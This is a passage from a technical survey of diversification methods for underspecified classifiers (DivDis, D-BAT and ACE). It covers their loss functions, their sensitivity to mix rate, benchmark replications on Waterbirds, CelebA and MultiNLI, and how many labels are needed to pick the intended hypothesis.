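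The D-BAT half of the proof is less secure at mix rates below 1. It assumes fully confident answers, which make the penalty infinite wherever the models agree. It then concludes that the second model must contradict the first everywhere, whatever the source loss. But if the source loss is cross-entropy, it is also infinite for a confident wrong answer, so the argument doesn't determine which term is larger. With less extreme probabilities, the result depends on α, as the formula for q shows. Benoit and colleagues observed the predicted behaviour when they trained linear classifiers on 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points, if α was large enough. When they used a small neural network instead, D-BAT misclassified training data at mix rates of 0.75 and 0.5.

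They then tested both losses on the digit-and-vehicle images, keeping the training data fixed and varying how often the unlabelled images broke the usual pairing of digits and vehicles. They scored each method by how accurately its best hypothesis recognised vehicles in held-out images, half of which broke the pairing. D-BAT did best when every unlabelled image broke the pairing, and DivDis did best when half of them did. Away from these settings, accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points. Both methods approached chance as the share of unlabelled images that broke the pairing approached zero. This is unavoidable, because unlabelled images that all keep the pairing cannot help to separate the rules.

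Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern even when they chose the best weight for the diversity term separately at each mix rate, using labelled images from outside the training distribution. Training more hypotheses didn't solve the problem either. They suggest estimating the mix rate and combining the two losses accordingly, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable mix rate.

The effect was much smaller on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where hair colour was the intended feature and gender the unintended one. Sequential DivDis reached 86.1% at a mix rate of 0.5 and 84.8% at a mix rate of 1, while D-BAT reached 82.8% and 84.6%. Each method again did best at the mix rate the proposition predicts, but by less than two points, and D-BAT was no better than DivDis even at a mix rate of 1, which should favour it.

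Unequal label frequencies may be part of the explanation. Two independent rules disagree on half of all inputs if at least one of them uses both labels equally often. If each gives label 1 to only 10% of inputs, independent rules disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. In general, the mix rate at which the correct pair has zero mutual information is

r* = p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0),

where p₁(0) is the share of target inputs to which the first rule gives label 0, and so on. Daniels and colleagues calculated r* for their own version of CelebA, in which few people are blond. When the actual mix rate was 0.75, r* was also 0.75, and when the actual mix rate was 1, r* was 0.96. If Benoit and colleagues' images were similarly unbalanced, DivDis would have had little to lose at a mix rate of 1.

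### ACE: setting a minimum instead of a target

ACE lets the researcher state the least amount of disagreement to expect, and it puts no pressure on the remaining inputs. With two heads and two labels, there are two disagreement groups. Group (0, 1) contains the inputs that the first head should label 0 and the second head 1, and group (1, 0) contains the reverse. The researcher sets a lower bound on each group's share of the target data. On each batch of target inputs, training then proceeds as follows:

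1. For every input, multiply the heads' probabilities to get the chance that it belongs to each group. For group (0, 1), this is p₁(0) p₂(1).
2. For each group, multiply its lower bound by the batch size and round down to get a number k. Select the k inputs with the highest chance of belonging to the group.
3. Treat the group's labels as correct for the selected inputs. An input selected for group (0, 1) adds −log p₁(0) − log p₂(1) to the loss, and an input selected for group (1, 0) adds −log p₁(1) − log p₂(0).
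4. Ignore the inputs that neither group has selected.

The result is multiplied by a weight and added to both heads' ordinary loss on the source labels. This general approach, in which a model trains on labels it produces itself, is called self-training, and the labels are called pseudo-labels.

In the example with ten disputed points, ACE selects five points per group if the lower bound for each group is 0.05. If the heads have learned the correct pair of rules with full confidence, the ten selected points are the disputed ones and the loss is zero. The other 90 points have no effect. With a lower bound of 0.25 for each group, ACE would select 50 points, and 40 of them would receive pseudo-labels that contradict one of the rules.

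A user would want to set the bound somewhat below a group's expected share, because small batches often contain too few of its members. Daniels and colleagues used 64 target images per batch, so a bound of 0.05 selects three images for each group. If the group's true share is exactly 0.05, about 37% of random batches contain fewer than three of its members, and training then encourages the heads to disagree on at least one image whose label is not in dispute.

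The lower bound starts at zero and rises by equal steps after each pass through the data. This probably helps because the heads begin with similar rules, so their early rankings are a poor guide to where the real conflicts are. A low bound limits the pseudo-labels to the inputs on which the heads already differ most. Daniels and colleagues compared training with and without this schedule. The schedule substantially improved ACE with a total bound of 0.5 at low mix rates, where the final bound is too high, but helped only modestly with a bound of 0.1.

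### Why confident disagreement moves the boundaries

The pseudo-label loss is low only when both heads are confident about the selected inputs. If a head's boundary runs through a dense cluster, many inputs lie close to it and get probabilities near 0.5, and the head's loss on each one that ACE selects is about 0.693. Moving the boundary into a gap between clusters reduces the loss on all of these inputs. Self-training methods generally rely on this because they assume that inputs form clusters whose members share a label, and that few inputs lie between clusters.

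The original square doesn't satisfy this assumption, since its points are spread evenly. Daniels and colleagues replaced them with a tight cluster at the centre of each quadrant, which makes the task considerably easier for ACE. On the evenly filled square, two straight boundaries through the centre, at 38.7 and 51.3 degrees to the horizontal, disagree on just 10% of the points, while "left or right" and "up or down" disagree on 50%. If the boundaries are sharp, that 10% satisfies a total lower bound of 0.1, and ACE does little to move them further apart. On the clustered square, the same two boundaries pass on either side of the clusters where "left or right" and "up or down" disagree. The steeper boundary therefore labels every point as "left or right" does, and the shallower one labels every point as "up or down" does. Once the heads disagree on part of a cluster, the cluster structure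 extends the disagreement to the rest of it.

It takes experiments to find out whether hard items form such clusters. Answers that look right but are wrong might differ clearly from sound answers in a model's internal features, or the difference might be gradual. If it is gradual, ACE could find a small region where the two heads confidently disagree, while both give the same label to many other undecided items.

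### Which losses give the correct pair the lowest score?

Daniels and colleagues compare the three losses using the idea of proper scoring. A scoring rule measures how well a prediction matches the truth, and it is proper if the truth itself always gets the best possible score. Here, the truth is the correct pair of rules, applied with full confidence, and the score is the diversity term without the source loss. Daniels and colleagues prove three propositions for two rules and two labels:

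- The mutual information in DivDis is proper if and only if the mix rate equals r*, which is 0.5 when both labels are equally common.
- The D-BAT penalty is proper if and only if the mix rate is 1.
- The ACE loss is proper if and only if neither group's lower bound exceeds its true share of the target data.

Each proof compares the correct pair's score with zero, the lowest value that any of the losses can take. Mutual information is zero only if the models' answers are independent, and the D-BAT penalty is zero only if the models disagree with certainty on every input. The ACE loss is zero if every selected input belongs to the group that selected it. The last proof treats the whole target dataset as one batch to avoid the difficulty with small batches.

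The table shows the correct pair's scores on the square for different numbers of disputed points, with balanced labels. As before, the mutual information is calculated for fully confident answers and the other losses for probabilities of 0.9. The ACE figures are averages over the selected points, with the total lower bound divided equally between the groups.

| Mix rate | Mutual information (DivDis) | D-BAT penalty | ACE, lower bound 0.1 | ACE, lower bound 0.5 |
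|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.368 | 1.563 | 0.211 | 1.969 |
| 0.25 | 0.131 | 1.336 | 0.211 | 1.309 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.957 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| 0.75 | 0.131 | 0.578 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.198 | 0.211 | 0.211 |

The lowest possible ACE loss at this level of confidence is 0.211. With a bound of 0.1, the correct pair reaches this minimum at all five mix rates.

A proper loss can still have other minima, and Daniels and colleagues describe proper scoring as "necessary but not sufficient" for finding the correct pair. Ordinary training is proper because the correct pair fits the source labels, but every other pair from the near-optimal set fits them too. ACE with a lower bound of zero has the same problem. Even with a positive bound, the heads can satisfy the loss by disagreeing about an unrelated feature, such as the brightness of a photograph, as long as they fit the source labels. Raising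 the bound rules out more of the wrong pairs, but once the bound exceeds the true mix rate, the correct pair no longer has the lowest loss.

An improper loss can still lead to the correct pair. The propositions leave out the source labels, and in the example with straight boundaries, fitting those labels exactly was enough to make the correct pair the best choice at a mix rate of 0.1.

### The comparison at five mix rates

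Daniels and colleagues tested the methods on six datasets at mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Three were synthetic: the clustered square, the digit-and-vehicle images and a similar set with digits and clothes. The other three were versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI with a complete spurious correlation. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In this version, negation words such as "never" appeared in all the contradictions and nowhere else in the source data. The researchers trained two hypotheses with every method and ran ACE with total lower bounds of 0.1 and 0.5. Their main measure was the improvement over ordinary training in recovering both rules, averaged over the datasets and three random seeds.

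ACE did better than DivDis and D-BAT when its lower bound on the mix rate was valid and fairly close to the true rate. A bound of 0.5 was invalid at the two lowest mix rates, and a bound of 0.1 was too loose when conflicts were common. A loose bound also hurt performance in a separate experiment on the original Waterbirds data, where the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images and half of the target images. The table gives average accuracy on birds and backgrounds, and worst-group accuracy on birds, which is accuracy on the subgroup of images where the model does worst.

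| Method | Birds, average (%) | Backgrounds, average (%) | Birds, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

With a bound of 0.1, ACE was well behind DivDis on the worst group and barely ahead of ordinary training. A bound of 0.5, which matched the true mix rate, gave the best results in all three columns, though ACE's lead over DivDis on birds was small compared with the variation between runs. D-BAT's poor result seems to depend on what its first model learns. When Daniels and colleagues trained one of the two models on background labels, D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose to 89.6%.

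A bound that was too high did less damage than the theory might suggest. On the three realistic datasets with a complete correlation, ACE with a bound of 0.5 roughly matched or beat every other method on worst-group accuracy across the mix rates. The gradual schedule may partly explain this, since the bound is still below the true mix rate early in training.

The two disagreement groups also differ in size on these datasets. At a mix rate of 0.5, one group makes up 49% of the CelebA target data and the other 1%. The split is 40% and 10% for Waterbirds, and 3% and 47% for MultiNLI. A lower bound of 0.25 for each group would be invalid on all three, even though the total of 0.5 is correct. Daniels and colleagues used one bound for the combined groups on these datasets and separate bounds on the balanced synthetic ones. When they tried both versions on every dataset, each version did better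 on the datasets they had originally used it for, and the choice made a significant difference. A user therefore needs some idea of both how many conflicts there are and how they divide between the groups to set ACE up well.

Some details of the comparison may have put D-BAT at a disadvantage. Daniels and colleagues tuned the weight of each method's diversity term at the datasets' default mix rates, which were mostly near 0.5, and used the same weights at the other mix rates. Because D-BAT trains two full models in sequence, they also gave each model half the batch size and half the training time.

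### Can the mix rate be estimated?

Daniels and colleagues use the validation loss to choose a lower bound without target labels. They calculate it on held-out data by adding the source loss to the diversity term on unlabelled target inputs. For ACE, the validation loss was almost perfectly correlated with test accuracy across the training runs. For DivDis and D-BAT, the strength of the correlation depended on the mix rate.

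The source loss alone was a much less reliable guide. It was uncorrelated with test accuracy for DivDis, and for ACE, a lower source loss tended to go with worse test accuracy. Lee and colleagues did find that accuracy on held-out source data was enough for tuning DivDis, but they used the original Waterbirds data, where some source images break the correlation. When the correlation is complete, a head that relies on the background can fit the source data perfectly.

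To estimate the mix rate, Daniels and colleagues train ACE repeatedly with different lower bounds and take the highest bound before the average loss per selected input rises. As long as the bound is below the true mix rate, there are enough real conflicts to select, and the average loss should stay about the same. When the bound is too high, some selected inputs get pseudo-labels that contradict what the heads have learned from the source data, and the loss should rise. In the example with ten disputed points, the correct pair has an average loss of 0.211 at a bound of 0.1. At a bound of 0.2, half of the selected points are undisputed and the average is 1.309.

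Daniels and colleagues tried this on the four image datasets. They varied both the total bound and the bound for the smaller group, then smoothed the resulting losses to make the rise easier to locate. The signal was very strong on the two synthetic datasets and moderately strong on Waterbirds and CelebA. On real data the loss rises gradually, so the method needs a threshold for how much of a rise to accept. Choosing the highest bound whose loss was in roughly the lowest fifth worked reasonably well. Daniels and colleagues call this threshold ad hoc because they chose it using the true mix rates and test results, which a real user would not have. They leave testing it on other datasets and models to future work. The search also requires many training runs.

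The estimate also assumes that the heads cannot easily disagree on inputs where the correct rules agree. A shortcut such as answer length, like the one in the camera example, would let them disagree there. The held-out hard items would also contain the shortcut, so the validation loss would stay low at mix rates above the true one, and the procedure would overestimate how many items the easy labels leave undecided.

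## Do the trained hypotheses include the intended one?

The losses described so far favour certain pairs of rules, but training may still produce others. Coverage means that the trained set contains the intended rule or a close approximation to it. Researchers can measure coverage on benchmarks because they can score every hypothesis against the correct target labels. They usually report the best hypothesis in the set, which they identify using labels from outside the source data. The accuracies in this section therefore show what the sets contained, but a user without such labels might not have known which hypothesis to pick.

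### Datasets with the exceptions removed

In 2022, Lee and colleagues made the spurious correlation in three standard datasets complete by deleting the source examples that broke it. In Waterbirds-CC, their version of Waterbirds, the source data show only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, while the unlabelled target data contain all four combinations of bird and background. They did the same to MultiNLI and to CelebA, where they tried four pairs of facial attributes. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Group DRO is an earlier method that concentrates training on whichever subgroup has the highest loss.

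| Dataset | Intended feature | Unintended feature | Ordinary training (%) | Group DRO (%) | DivDis, 2 heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | Bird | Background | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA-CC, pair 1 | Open mouth | Lipstick | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| CelebA-CC, pair 2 | Attractiveness | Smile | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| CelebA-CC, pair 3 | Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
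| CelebA-CC, pair 4 | Heavy makeup | Big lips | 23.0 | 21.7 | 73.5 |
| MultiNLI-CC | Relation between sentences | Negation words | 22.8 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, or 33.3% on MultiNLI-CC, which has three labels. Ordinary training scored far below 50% on Waterbirds-CC because it relied on the background, which points to the wrong answer whenever a bird is in an unusual place. Group DRO had no source examples from the subgroups it normally helps. DivDis did worse than both methods on one pair, wavy hair and high cheekbones. Ordinary training did fairly well there, so the intended feature may have been the easier of the two to learn. DivDis may have lost that solution by training its heads together.

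Choosing between hypotheses explains very little of the gain on Waterbirds-CC, because the sets trained by other methods contained no good bird classifier to choose. An ensemble of two ordinary networks reached 34.8% accuracy on the worst group, and 36.0% when Lee and colleagues used target labels to pick the better network. Two models trained with Teney and colleagues' gradient penalty reached 33.4%.

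DivDis also found the photograph rule on the digit-and-vehicle images, where its better head exceeded 75% accuracy while ordinary training and Group DRO stayed near 50%. In a variant of the square, Lee and colleagues added noise to horizontal position, so that "left or right" made some errors on the source data while "up or down" made none. The second head still found the vertical boundary. When they trained 20 linear heads on the original square, the boundaries spanned the whole range of straight lines that fit the source labels, including the diagonal. But a straight line through the centre can vary only in its angle, so the range is easy to cover.

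### D-BAT's six datasets

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT in the same year on three artificial datasets with complete correlations and three natural ones. The first artificial dataset consists of handwritten digits whose colour reveals the label. The other two join a digit to a picture of clothing or a vehicle. Office-Home, one of the natural datasets, covers 65 kinds of everyday object. Its labelled images were product pictures and clip art, and its test images were ordinary photographs. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary training, then of the better of two D-BAT models when the unlabelled images came from the test distribution and when they came from elsewhere.

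| Dataset | Ordinary (%) | D-BAT, test distribution (%) | Ordinary (%) | D-BAT, other images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3 | 90.2 | 27.1 | 90.1 |
| Digits and clothes | 52.9 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 89.0 |
| Digits and vehicles | 50.0 | 73.3 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 88.7 | – | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 80.3 | 88.8 |

In the second test on coloured digits, the labelled and test images showed the digits 0 to 4, and the unlabelled images showed 5 to 9 in random colours. D-BAT did as well as before, so the unlabelled images didn't need to include the digits it was tested on. The choice of unlabelled images mattered much more in the vehicle task, as described earlier.

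The natural datasets give weaker evidence. D-BAT gained 2.7 points on Waterbirds, where 5% of the labelled images already break the correlation. On Office-Home, any gain was within the variation between runs. The gain on Camelyon17 was 12.8 points, but the penalty weight was only one millionth, so it is hard to attribute the whole gain to a second model that found a different feature.

Pagliardini and colleagues chose the model with the higher accuracy on labelled validation images. In the artificial datasets, the spurious feature was random in those images, so the choice depended on labelled exceptions to the spurious correlation, which the training data lacked.

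### Hospitals and chest drains

DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on Camelyon17 when Lee and colleagues gave it about 600,000 unlabelled images. The best of five other methods with access to unlabelled images reached 86.7%. The most comparable D-BAT figure is 88.8%, because both methods then used unlabelled images from a hospital other than the test hospital. Nobody knows what the competing rules are in this dataset. The result shows that one head classified well, but the other could have differed from it for many reasons.

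The chest X-rays described earlier have a known shortcut, the drain. Lee and colleagues trained two heads and selected the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain. They computed AUROC separately for patients with and without drains.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, all patients | AUROC, drain | AUROC, no drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.883 | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.717 |
| Pseudo-labels | 0.898 | 0.835 | 0.904 | 0.721 |
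| DivDis | 0.934 | 0.836 | 0.902 | 0.737 |

The pseudo-label method, which used the unlabelled images without training for disagreement, accounts for 0.004 of the 0.020 gain on patients without drains. DivDis helped, but a gap of 0.165 remained between patients with and without drains. The head it selected probably still relied partly on drains, or the untreated cases are harder to detect. Balancing the unlabelled images also required knowing which ones showed a drain, which a user who doesn't know what the shortcut is could not do.

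### When there are four rules to find

Most of these tests have two obvious candidate rules and two hypotheses. The collages described earlier have four candidate rules, one for each small image. Lee and colleagues ran DivDis on them with two heads and with four. A fair comparison is a model trained on one of the images while the others vary at random. The table shows how much of the gap between chance and that model's accuracy the best head closed.

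| Heads | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 46% | 8% |
| 4 | 63% | 59% | 18% |

Both versions classified the digit almost perfectly. With two heads, the head that did not specialise in the digit probably used a mixture of house number and clothing, because it did better than chance on both. Extra heads helped here, but even four heads learned little of the photograph rule.

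### What happened when others ran the methods again

Benoit and colleagues re-ran both methods with the original code in 2023, and Daniels and colleagues compared them with ACE in 2025. Several of the later figures are well below the original ones.

| Test | Original result (%) | Later result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, worst group | 82.4 | 70.5 (Benoit and colleagues) |
| DivDis on ordinary Waterbirds, worst group | 81.0 to 85.6 | 67.7 (Daniels and colleagues) |
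| D-BAT on ordinary Waterbirds, average | 88.7 | 60.2 (Daniels and colleagues) |

The set-ups differed. Lee and colleagues rebuilt Waterbirds and randomly altered the images during training, whereas Benoit and colleagues used the public version and left the images unaltered to treat both methods alike. The baseline, ordinary training, reached 30.1% on the worst group in Benoit and colleagues' experiment, compared with 7.0% in Lee and colleagues' paper. In another of Benoit and colleagues' experiments, DivDis reached 81.3% on Waterbirds.

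The D-BAT discrepancy is the largest, and the training settings may explain much of it. Pagliardini and colleagues trained for 300 passes through the data with a penalty weight of 0.0001. Daniels and colleagues used a weight of 0.15 and only five passes, split between the two models. Their worst-group accuracy for D-BAT also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19.4 points, compared with 8.1 for DivDis and 2.3 for ACE with a lower bound of 0.5. DivDis still outperformed ordinary training in both re-runs, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on details that the loss function does not specify.

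### Diversity alone guarantees nothing

Benoit and colleagues argue that no amount of diversity is enough to ensure that the trained hypotheses include the intended one. They first note that a sufficiently flexible network can fit the source labels and still label n target points in any of 2ⁿ ways. For 100 points, that is about 1.27 × 10³⁰ labellings. A hypothesis is at least 90% accurate if it differs from the intended rule on ten points or fewer, and only about 1.9 × 10¹³ labellings are that close to any one hypothesis. A set would therefore need more than 6 × 10¹⁶ hypotheses to guarantee that at least one is 90% accurate, whatever the intended rule is.

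Spreading the hypotheses out need not ensure that they include the intended one. Proposition 2 of their paper shows that, for n target points with two labels, there is a set of 2n − 1 hypotheses in which any two agree on at most half the points and none labels more than half of them correctly.

In an example with four points, the correct label of every point is 1. One hypothesis answers 0000, and six others give label 1 to exactly two points: 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 and 0011. That makes seven hypotheses, which is 2 × 4 − 1. No two of them agree on more than two points. For instance, 1100 and 1010 agree on only the first and last points, and 1100 and 0011 agree on none. Yet six of the hypotheses get only two points right, and 0000 gets none.

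For larger n, the proof uses a Hadamard code, a list of 2n rows of n labels in which any two rows differ in at least n/2 places. If we pick one row and flip all the labels in every column where it differs from the intended rule, that row becomes the intended rule. The distances between rows stay the same, because flipping a column changes both rows in any pair. The other 2n − 1 rows are therefore each wrong on at least half the points. Benoit and colleagues prove a similar result for a prime number of classes q when n is a power of q, with qn − 1 hypotheses that are each right on at most 1/q of the points.

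The proposition is slightly too general, because Hadamard codes exist only for some values of n, such as 4, 8 and 100. With ten points, at most 12 labellings can be that far apart, so a set of 19 is impossible. This hardly affects the argument. More importantly, the proposition shows only that a bad set exists, and gives no reason to think that training would find one. It also assumes that the source data determine none of the target labels. In the square, the source labels determine the labels of half the target points, so any hypothesis that fits the source labels is right on at least half of the target data, and only its accuracy on the rest is uncertain.

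### Networks prefer some rules to others

Training favours some of the 2ⁿ labellings over others. Pagliardini and colleagues say they want hypotheses that are diverse but simple, and describe D-BAT as a search within "the top-k simplest hypotheses". If k is small and the intended rule is among those k, the count above no longer matters.

Benoit and colleagues tested whether diversified hypotheses stay close to what networks prefer. They trained two new networks, from different random starting points, on the labels that a hypothesis gave to a set of images, and measured how often the two networks agreed on held-out images. High agreement means that networks readily learn the rule. For comparison, they also measured agreement for the intended labelling and for a labelling with correct source labels but random labels elsewhere. The networks in this table started from random weights.

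| Labelling | CIFAR-10, agreement score | CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, agreement score | Waterbirds, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.83 | 100 | 0.84 | 100 |
| Random on the target data | 0.63 | 50.0 | 0.55 | 50.0 |
| D-BAT | 0.82 | 60.1 | 0.89 | 25.3 |
| DivDis | 0.81 | 57.3 | 0.91 | 28.9 |

The scores support Pagliardini and colleagues' description, since both methods found rules that networks learn about as easily as the intended one. But networks learn many rules easily, and the accuracies show that the two in each trained set usually did not include the intended one. The CIFAR-10 result was similar for two other kinds of network.

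Pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 59.1% for D-BAT and 81.3% for DivDis, although the agreement scores stayed high at 0.86 for both methods. ImageNet includes dozens of bird species, so the networks had probably learned features for telling birds apart before training on Waterbirds.

### The choice of network

Benoit and colleagues then compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. The table shows six. ResNet50 is a convolutional network and ViT is a vision transformer. MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are ways to pretrain on images without using labels. Waterbirds-CC figures are for the worst group and Office-Home figures are averages.

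| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT (%) | Waterbirds-CC, DivDis (%) | Office-Home, D-BAT (%) | Office-Home, DivDis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, none | 15.0 | 25.0 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet labels | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| ResNet50, MoCo-v2 | 36.1 | 49.4 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| ViT, ImageNet labels | 57.2 | 22.7 | 79.2 | 70.7 |
| ViT, MAE | 55.5 | 38.9 | 61.9 | 47.9 |
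| ViT, DINO | 47.6 | 11.2 | 61.6 | 10.3 |

The best network for one dataset was not the best for the other, and on each dataset the second-best network scored between 10 and 20 points lower than the best. A ViT pretrained with ImageNet labels was best on Office-Home, but with DivDis on Waterbirds-CC it did much worse than chance. Some of the variation on Office-Home has little to do with diversification, because ordinary training with the same ViT already reached 75.9%. On Waterbirds-CC, none of the ten networks exceeded 35.6% with ordinary training, so the differences there reflect how well each network could learn a second rule.

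A more controlled experiment shows that the best architecture also depends on the unlabelled data. The intended rule divided the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two groups of five. Benoit and colleagues also used two artificial rules, one that a simple fully connected network (an MLP) tends to learn and one that ResNet18, a small convolutional network, tends to learn. The source data contained only images on which all three rules agreed. In one set of unlabelled images, the intended rule conflicted with the MLP's rule on every image and with ResNet18's on half of them. In the other set, this was reversed.

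| Rule that always conflicts with the intended one | D-BAT with MLP (%) | D-BAT with ResNet18 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's preferred rule | 89.2 | 56.7 |
| ResNet18's preferred rule | 55.4 | 77.0 |

D-BAT's first model learns whatever its architecture is biased toward, so the architecture determines whether the unlabelled data have the mix rate that suits D-BAT. The same architecture can therefore succeed or fail on the same labelled data. Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern with a vision transformer and ResNet18. They expect DivDis to behave similarly but did not test it, because its joint training makes the experiment hard to design.

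### Why more hypotheses rarely helped

If the intended rule is the third or fourth simplest, training more hypotheses should eventually find it. Benoit and colleagues tried this with the second-best network for each method and dataset, which left room to improve. On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's second model reached 57.1% on the worst group, while the third, fourth and fifth reached about 45%. DivDis fell from 49.4% with two heads to 48.4% with five. The changes on Office-Home were also small. With as many as 64 heads, DivDis got worse, possibly because its loss averages over all pairs of heads and training no longer reduces it properly.

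With only two labels, the D-BAT penalty itself discourages a useful third model. Suppose the first model is certain that an input has label 0 and the second is certain that it has label 1. A third model cannot contradict both. Its average penalty against the other two is 1.204 if it gives one label a probability of 0.9, but only 0.693 if it gives each label 0.5. The penalty therefore favours a third model that is undecided on exactly the inputs where the first two disagree.

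DivDis is limited instead by the number of separate features in the target data, which the user may not know and which determines whether extra heads help. In the square, "up or down" is the only labelling that fits the source labels and is independent of "left or right" across the four quadrants, so a third head has to share information with at least one of those two labellings. The collages have room for four heads because their four parts vary independently in the unlabelled data.

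Another approach is to list every rule in the near-optimal set. *REALITrees* (2026) does this for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple questions, and uses the resulting trees as a committee whose disagreements show which items to label next. The list is complete for the kind of trees considered, but it doesn't help if no tree on it expresses the intended rule. Large neural networks have too many near-optimal rules to list.

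If a set of trained hypotheses doesn't include the intended rule, extra labels can only select the least bad hypothesis. Agreement within the set also becomes unreliable, because all the hypotheses may give the same wrong answer to a hard item. Disagreement is still somewhat informative. If two hypotheses fit all the easy labels but answer a hard item differently, those labels don't settle which answer is right, even if neither hypothesis is the intended rule. Whether this matters depends on what the two hypotheses are.

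### Disagreement on the wrong grounds

Hypotheses can disagree for reasons unrelated to the question the labels were supposed to answer. Two earlier examples were a D-BAT model that reverses its answers on images from a different camera and ACE heads that disagree about the brightness of a photograph. The labels are consistent with such rules if no source photograph is dark or comes from that camera. But a person checking the flagged photographs would learn only that they are dark, or which camera took them.

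As a remedy, Daniels and colleagues suggest penalising differences between the network's internal representations of source and target inputs, so that the heads cannot easily distinguish the two. Pagliardini and colleagues had already described a drawback of this approach. On the coloured digits, a network could satisfy the penalty by keeping colour, which is the same in both sets of images, and discarding shape, the intended feature. Hard items create a further difficulty because they may differ from easy ones in ways that matter for the answer.

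### Tuning without target labels

The weights also affect coverage, and researchers have often chosen them using target labels. Lee and colleagues examined how much DivDis depends on how it is tuned. On ordinary Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 85.6% when they tuned it for worst-group accuracy and 81.0% when they tuned it for average target accuracy. With the same change in tuning, JTT, an earlier method that gives extra weight to source examples a first model got wrong, fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. On CelebA, DivDis scored 55.0% with either tuning, while JTT scored 81.1% with worst-group tuning and 40.6% with average tuning.

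They also claim that source accuracy is enough to tune DivDis, but their evidence comes from data with an incomplete correlation. Daniels and colleagues object that this approach should fail when the correlation is complete. On Waterbirds-CC, source accuracy can still be used to rule out a weight so large that the heads stop fitting the labels, but not to tell whether either head has learned to recognise birds.

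Tuning D-BAT may mostly be a matter of rejecting penalty weights that are too large. Daniels and colleagues found that D-BAT's source loss closely tracked its test accuracy, unlike the source losses of DivDis and ACE. Errors on the source data are an early sign that the penalty is too strong. On ordinary Waterbirds, they selected D-BAT's models by source accuracy because using the combined validation loss gave extremely poor results.

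Nobody has an equally simple test for choosing the network. Benoit and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide, since the most accurate network they compared, a ViT pretrained with MAE, did not give the best results on either dataset. They ranked the networks by target accuracy, which requires reliable target labels. ACE's combined validation loss needs no target labels and might work for choosing a network, but Daniels and colleagues used it only to choose settings for a fixed network, ResNet50 for images and BERT for text.

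## How is the intended hypothesis picked out, and with how many labels?

Even if the set of trained hypotheses contains the intended rule, the source labels can't show which hypothesis it is. Disambiguation means using further information to choose one. In the square, a single correct label from the top right quadrant is enough.

### Three ways to choose a head

Lee and colleagues describe three ways to choose between DivDis heads. Their usual method is active querying. For every target input x, they add up the distances |f_i(x) − f_j(x)| between the predictions of all pairs of heads. Someone then labels the m inputs with the highest totals (m was 16 in most experiments), and the head with the most correct answers is chosen.

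Random querying means labelling m target inputs picked at random. Many of these labels will be wasted on inputs where the heads agree. But people can label the inputs before training starts, because the choice of inputs doesn't depend on the heads.

The third method needs no target labels. Grad-CAM uses a network's gradients to draw a heat map of the image regions that most affected a prediction. Lee and colleagues applied it to one of the digit-and-vehicle source images. Both heads gave the same label, but one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the photograph. Anyone who knows that the label should describe the vehicle can choose the right head from that one image. If a dataset already has outlines of its objects, a program could make the comparison instead.

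If all three methods pick the same head, they differ only in the effort they require. On the digit-and-vehicle images, active querying found the better head with one label, and random querying found it with 32.

Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with two methods that train on the extra labels, using Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. One added labelled examples from the missing subgroups to the ordinary training data. The other trained a network as usual and then retrained its last layer on a small set balanced across the subgroups. DivDis with four target labels beat both methods with 128 labels. Those methods had to learn a better classifier from the extra labels, while DivDis only had to choose between two it had already trained. However, it had used unlabelled target data to train them, so its advantage did not come from the four labels alone.

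### How many labels does the choice need?

Lee and colleagues derive a sufficient number of labels from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over a random sample is likely to be from the true average. Suppose there are N heads, and let Δ be the difference between the error rates of the best head and the second best on the target data. Someone correctly labels m target inputs drawn independently at random. For any one head, the probability that its error rate on the sample differs from its true error rate by more than ε is at most

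2 exp(−2mε²).

If every head's measured error rate is within Δ/2 of the true one, the best head still comes out best. Setting ε = Δ/2 gives each head a probability of at most 2 exp(−mΔ²/2) of missing that margin. The probability that at least one of the N heads misses it is therefore at most 2N exp(−mΔ²/2). Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for m gives

m = 2 (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ².

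For two heads and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 2 ln 80, or 8.76.

| Difference in accuracy, Δ | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 36 |
| 0.8 | 14 |

The number of labels needed depends much less on the number of heads than on the difference Δ between them. With 100 heads and a Δ of 0.2, the formula gives 415 labels, less than twice as many as with two heads. However, the two best heads in a large set may be very similar, which makes Δ small.

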